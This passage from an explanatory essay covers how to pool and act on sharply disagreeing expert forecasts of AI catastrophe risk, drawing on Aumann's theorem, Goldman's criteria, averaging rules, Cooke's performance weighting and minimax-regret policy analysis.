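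Kelly thinks that even people who have judged the evidence correctly should take other people's judgments into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to several colleagues, who each independently declare it unsound. The mathematician should become less confident, because even good mathematicians make mistakes they can't see. In Kelly's view, a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and what other people made of it, and the balance varies from case to case.

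People who have misjudged the evidence usually feel as sure as people who haven't, so a sceptic and a concerned participant could both read Kelly and conclude that they were the one entitled to hold firm. His view is more useful to an outsider, as a reason to examine the arguments before averaging the forecasts. A computer-checked proof should outweigh many doubters. The evidence about AI catastrophe is much less decisive, so other people's judgements should count for more, provided they reached them independently.

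### Why Aumann's theorem doesn't make them agree

A mathematical result seems to rule out lasting disagreement between rational people. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then they must assign the event the same probability. Common knowledge means that both know the numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

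To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Ines gives an event probability *q*₁ and Tom gives it *q*₂. In every situation that their common knowledge leaves open, Ines would give the event probability *q*₁, since otherwise her number would not be common knowledge. So the event's prior probability, averaged over these situations, is *q*₁. By the same reasoning about Tom, it is also *q*₂. They have the same prior, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

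Aumann illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Both people start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Ines tosses the coin once and gets heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Tom tosses it once and gets tails, so he puts the chance of heads at 1/3. When they tell each other their numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

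But Ines would also have said 2/3 if she had tossed the coin four times and got three heads. If Tom doesn't know how many tosses she made, he can't tell how much evidence she has. Tom and Ines have to revise their probabilities and exchange them again, and the theorem implies that they will continue until they agree. Similarly, a reader can't tell from an AI researcher's forecast of 20% how much the researcher knows.

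Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for AI risk:

- The two camps had different priors.
- People don't reliably update as Bayes' theorem requires. Aumann mentions a suggestion by the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think.
- Even if both people update correctly, each has to know that the other does. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies this as one of four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his statement of the theorem leaves out.

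The participants at least learned each other's numbers, so ignorance of them can't explain why they still disagreed. Aumann's paper also helps explain when the Delphi method should work. He thought reconciling people's probabilities makes sense if they are indirectly exchanging information, but not if they simply have different priors. Feedback between rounds can therefore bring a panel closer to the truth when its members know different things, but if they differ only in their priors, agreement would mean that some of them had given in.

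### How an outsider can choose between experts

An official who isn't an expert can't settle a disagreement between forecasts by checking the technical arguments. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five sources of evidence a novice could use to justify trusting one expert over another: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

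**Arguments.** A novice who doesn't understand the arguments can still notice whether one side answers objections and the other doesn't. Goldman thinks answering them is a sign of greater expertise, though a smooth speaker can create the same impression. This test doesn't clearly favour AI researchers or superforecasters, because the two camps in the adversarial collaboration understood each other's arguments fairly well and both had replies.

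Another expert's agreement with a claim adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose devoted followers would agree with him either way. AI researchers are more independent than that, but they learn from the same papers and conferences. The superforecasters in the XPT worked in teams and tend to share the method of starting from how often similar things have happened. The size of either group is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence it offers.

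Assessments of a forecaster by others include academic degrees and professional credentials. Publication at a leading AI conference is a sign that other specialists thought a researcher's work was sound, but they weren't judging the researcher's forecasts. The title of superforecaster is a sign of accuracy on mostly short-range questions, not knowledge of AI. Each credential covers only part of what someone needs to forecast what AI will be like in 2100.

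AI researchers often have careers and investments that depend on AI, while most superforecasters have less at stake. These interests may bias the researchers' forecasts. Goldman cites a review of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of this difference may arise because companies choose to study drugs they expect to do well. Goldman warns that outsiders find it especially hard to detect a bias shared by a whole field, because every expert they consult for a second opinion may have it too.

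Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. In the XPT, AI experts did better than superforecasters on AI questions, and the two groups did about equally well overall. This is a reason to give AI researchers' forecasts more weight on what AI will be able to do in the next few years. It doesn't help in weighing forecasts of extinction risk, because accuracy on the resolved questions was unrelated to people's estimates of that risk.

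For the long-run risk, then, an outsider has no strong reason to ignore either group.

### Two ways to average 20% and 0.12%

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean:

(0.20 + 0.0012) / 2 = 0.1006, or about 10.1%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012. For two forecasts, this rule multiplies the odds and takes the square root:

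√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, which is a probability of about 1.7%.

The two results differ by a factor of six because the arithmetic mean responds to absolute differences between probabilities, while the geometric mean of odds responds to ratios. If the sceptic's forecast fell from 0.12% to 0.012%, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.54%. Adamczewski likewise notes that an arithmetic mean gives very little weight to the difference between 1% and 0.1%, even though one is ten times the other. If the concerned participant's forecast instead rose from 20% to 40%, the arithmetic mean would double to about 20%, while the geometric mean would rise only to 2.8%.

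The arithmetic mean makes sense if one forecaster is right and nobody knows which. Suppose one engineer says a footbridge has a 50% chance of collapsing under the next person to cross, and another says one in a billion. The arithmetic mean is 25%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1 in 32,000. Someone who has no idea which engineer to believe should stay off the bridge. *Average probabilities, not log odds* also favors the arithmetic mean when someone hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another.

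The geometric mean makes more sense if both forecasters are trying to estimate the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Such errors cancel when we multiply the odds, but not when we add the probabilities. The geometric mean of our two forecasts is 1.7%, which implies that both forecasters were wrong by a factor of about 14, in opposite directions.

The rules also differ when new evidence arrives. Suppose both forecasters see the alarming event from the earlier example, which multiplies each person's odds of a catastrophe by ten. The geometric mean of their odds also rises tenfold, giving a probability of 14.8%. The result is the same whether we pool the forecasts before or after the event.

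With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on whether forecasts are pooled before or after updating. Updating the pooled 10.1% gives 52.8%, but pooling the updated forecasts of 71.4% and 1.2% gives 36.3%. The results differ because the concerned participant had thought the event that prompted the update more likely than the sceptic had, so its occurrence should also increase our trust in the concerned participant. If we raise that person's weight from 50% to about 73%, as Bayes' theorem requires, pooling the updated forecasts also gives 52.8%. Anyone who treats the weights as each participant's probability of being right therefore has to revise them as new evidence arrives.

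In tests on large collections of resolved questions, the geometric mean of odds has tended to be more accurate than the arithmetic mean. But these were mostly short-range questions, and forecasters rarely differ on them as much as the two camps do about catastrophe. The geometric mean is also unusable if anyone answers 0% or 100%, because a single 0% makes the result 0% whatever everyone else says, so Adamczewski couldn't use it on AI Impacts' data. Analysts can replace extreme answers with less extreme ones, but the result then depends heavily on the limit they choose. Adamczewski found that the arithmetic mean of AI Impacts' data roughly matches the geometric mean after raising every probability below 10% to 10% and lowering every probability above 90% to 90%.

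The two camps seem to have different pictures of how the world works, so the arithmetic mean probably fits their disagreement better. The geometric mean is more suitable within a camp, where people share a picture and differ about the details. However, the arithmetic mean of 10.1% is almost exactly half of the concerned camp's 20% because we gave the camps equal weight. If we gave the concerned camp only a 10% chance of being right, the mean would be 2.1%. The arithmetic mean conveniently reflects how much we trust each camp, but we can't use it to work out how much trust they deserve.

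A larger survey wouldn't resolve this either. If half of a population said 20% and half said 0.12%, the arithmetic mean from 100 random respondents would typically be off by about one percentage point, and the geometric mean would typically fall between 1.3% and 2.2%. With 10,000 respondents, both would be very precise, but the arithmetic mean would still be about 10.1% and the geometric mean about 1.7%. Who is invited also matters more than how many people are. If three quarters of the population said 0.12%, the two means would be 5.1% and 0.45%.

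### When to make the pooled number more extreme

Forecasting organisations sometimes push a pooled probability closer to 0% or 100%, which is called extremising. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) gives two reasons why this can improve accuracy. Forecasts can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near the ends of the scale tend to pull the average towards 50%. Forecasters also give less extreme probabilities because each knows only part of the available information.

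Suppose two detectives each start out thinking a suspect is 50% likely to be guilty. They find separate pieces of evidence, and each moves to 70%. Both kinds of mean give 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the two likelihood ratios of 7/3 and get odds of about 5.4 to 1, or a probability of about 84%. If the detectives had found the same piece of evidence, 70% would be correct and extremising would make the combined forecast less accurate.

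The base rate, which is how often such events usually happen, also matters. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends moving the average forecast away from the base rate rather than away from 50%. If the base rate is 5% and two people with separate evidence both say 20%, their combined evidence supports about 54%. Pushing 20% away from 50% would instead lower the forecast. The paper's method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data, and did so more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

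None of this justifies extremising the forecasts of AI catastrophe. The two camps had spent eight weeks sharing their evidence, so there was probably little private information left to combine. They also disagreed partly because they started from different base rates. Squaring the pooled odds behind the 1.7% would give 0.03%, lower than even the median sceptic's forecast. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* warns more generally that extremising gives analysts one more number to choose.

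### Cooke's performance weights

An organiser can test the experts before weighting their forecasts, instead of weighting everyone equally. Roger Cooke developed the best-known method at Delft University of Technology and described it in his 1991 book, *Experts in Uncertainty*. The experts answer about ten test questions from their own field. They don't know the answers, but the organiser does or soon will. For each quantity, the experts give a low, a middle and a high value. They should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the high one.

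These three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Cooke compares these expected shares, *p*ᵢ, with the shares that the expert actually got, *s*ᵢ. For *N* questions, he calculates

2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

which is 0 when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

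Suppose an expert gives ranges for ten questions, and the true answer falls outside the range once. Of the other nine answers, five fall on one side of the expert's middle estimates and four on the other. This expert's calibration score is 0.68. An overconfident expert whose ranges miss six of the ten answers, three at each end, scores about 0.002.

Scoring calibration alone would reward experts for giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by informativeness, and is zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The well-calibrated expert would get more than 99% of the weight even if the overconfident one were twice as informative. The organiser then uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the questions that matter.

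Organisers have used the method on questions about volcanoes, nuclear safety and disease. A 2019 study used it to combine 22 experts' judgements about melting ice sheets, and the IPCC drew on this study for its low-confidence projections of sea-level rise.

In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested whether performance weights work on questions that were not used to set them. For each of 33 studies, they set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies, a result that would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. The performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but somewhat less well calibrated. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage for performance weights in an earlier set of studies.

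Colson and Cooke's result is good evidence that experts who do well on some test questions also do well on similar ones. It can't show that they do well on the questions that matter, because most of those still have no known answer. An expert on ice sheets can at least be tested on how ice sheets have behaved recently, and the same physics will apply later in the century.

For transformative technology, organisers could try three kinds of test question. Questions about results that an AI laboratory has obtained but not yet published would test knowledge of what AI can do. Questions about what share of hospitals or law firms will be using some system a year from now would test knowledge of adoption. Obscure historical questions, such as how long it took for half the factories in a particular country to install electric motors, would test whether people have a realistic sense of how fast societies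 change, which the two camps disagree about.

The choice of test questions would affect whose forecasts get more weight. The same people can look well calibrated on one set of questions and overconfident on another, as the forecasters Epoch AI studied did on benchmarks and revenue. A fair test for forecasts about society would need both kinds of question.

Such a test is unlikely to change the pooled estimate of extinction risk much. If accuracy on checkable questions is unrelated to how high someone puts the risk, giving accurate forecasters more weight will add weight to some high estimates and some low ones. Weighting by accuracy looks more useful for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects over the next five or ten years, where the test questions can closely resemble the real ones.

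### Discounting for what people share

Pooling rules usually count people, but ten people who rely on one report shouldn't count as ten sources. Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a certain distinction about language, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen didn't believe that so many students had reached their teachers' conclusion independently. Kelly adds that a student who agrees with a teacher may be just as reliable as the teacher, but the student's opinion isn't a second piece of evidence.

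Statisticians have a formula for the discount when people's errors are equally large and equally correlated. If the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, then *n* people are worth

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. A hundred researchers with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 3.3 independent people. Ten people from varied backgrounds with a correlation of 0.05 are worth about 6.9, so the smaller group would produce the more accurate average. Organisers could estimate *r* from resolved questions by checking how often people were wrong in the same direction.

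When too few questions have resolved, organisers can ask respondents where they trained, where they work and which sources influenced them most. They can then group respondents with similar answers and average within each group before averaging across groups. Suppose eight employees of one laboratory all give an event a 30% chance, and two outsiders with different sources give it 5% and 10%. The ordinary average is 25.5%, but it falls to 15% if the eight employees count as one group and each outsider as another.

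Counting the eight employees as one source could also be too harsh, since they may agree because each has seen strong evidence in their own work. Asking for their reasons would help distinguish independent evidence from repetition. It is reasonable to count them as one source if all eight mention the same internal presentation, but not if they describe eight different experiments.

Incentives need a different correction, because they can push a whole group's answers in one direction. Grouping the eight employees would give a shared bias less influence but wouldn't remove it. An analyst could lower their 30% to correct for the bias, but few surveys provide any evidence of how large it is. It may be better to show the result with and without people who have a financial stake. If the two results are close, the incentives probably don't affect the conclusion much.

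All these adjustments give analysts room to get the answer they want. An analyst who thinks the risk is low can always find a reason to discount forecasters who think it is high, and vice versa. Organisers can reduce this problem by publishing their rules for grouping and weighting forecasts before they see any.

### Deciding without agreement

Disagreeing forecasts lead to different decisions about a precaution only if the probability needed to justify its cost lies between them. If a $1 billion precaution would certainly prevent a loss of $1,000 billion, it is worth taking when the loss is more than 0.1% likely, so even the median sceptic's forecast of 0.12% would justify it. If the same precaution cost $300 billion, it would be worth taking only when the loss was more than 30% likely, which is higher than the median concerned participant's forecast.

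Acting on a single pooled number is reasonable when decisions are frequent, mistakes are tolerable and results come back quickly. A company that schedules thousands of outdoor events can pool several weather forecasts, follow the result and improve its weights every month. If it wants to minimise its expected loss and doesn't know which forecaster is right, it should use the arithmetic mean of the forecasts, because its expected loss is the average of the losses that the forecasters predict. But a government deciding what to do about the risk of an AI catastrophe may get only one chance, and a pooled number would hide how much depends on which forecasters are right.

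The alternative is to keep the range and look for a policy that does tolerably well across it. Suppose that the two camps' probabilities refer to a disaster that would cost $1,000 billion, and a government has three options. It can do nothing, spend $5 billion on measures that halve the risk, or spend $60 billion on measures that remove 90% of it. The expected total costs, in billions of dollars, would be:

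| Policy | If the risk is 0.12% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.2 | 17 | 101 | 200 |
| Moderate measures | 5.6 | 13.5 | 55 | 105 |
| Strict measures | 60.1 | 61.7 | 70 | 80 |

The moderate measures are cheapest at both pooled numbers, so the government doesn't have to choose a pooling rule. If either camp is exactly right, they are no longer the cheapest, costing $4.4 billion more than the best policy if the sceptic is right and $25 billion more if the concerned participant is right. But doing nothing could cost $120 billion more than the best policy, and the strict measures about $59 billion more. Decision theorists call this difference regret, and one common way to decide when people can't agree on a probability is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

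This approach works best when a government can start with moderate measures and change them later. Reporting rules and emergency plans are easy to tighten or drop as evidence arrives. A policy that is hard to reverse needs a stronger case, and so does a delay that would make later action impossible.

Critics can fairly object that a wide enough range justifies almost anything. Individual forecasts at the end of the adversarial collaboration ran from 0.0001% to 55%, so supporters of strict rules and supporters of no rules could both cite a forecast in their favour. Minimising the largest regret doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the most extreme forecasts. If the range in the example ran up to 55%, the moderate measures could cost up to $165 billion more than the best policy, and the strict ones up to $60 billion more. The recommendation would switch to the strict measures,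 possibly because of a single forecaster.

A government can limit this by choosing a rule for setting the range beforehand and applying it to both ends. It could use the middle half of the forecasts, as Adamczewski does when he shows how much AI researchers disagree, or include an extreme forecast only if its author gives reasons that other experts take seriously. Either rule might exclude the only correct forecast, so the government should also read the arguments behind the forecasts it leaves out.

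It can also publish the probability at which each policy becomes the best choice. In the example, doing nothing has the lowest expected cost below 1%, the moderate measures between 1% and 13.75%, and the strict measures above that. An official who prefers a policy on grounds of expected cost would then have to defend a probability in that policy's range, such as one above 13.75% for the strict measures.
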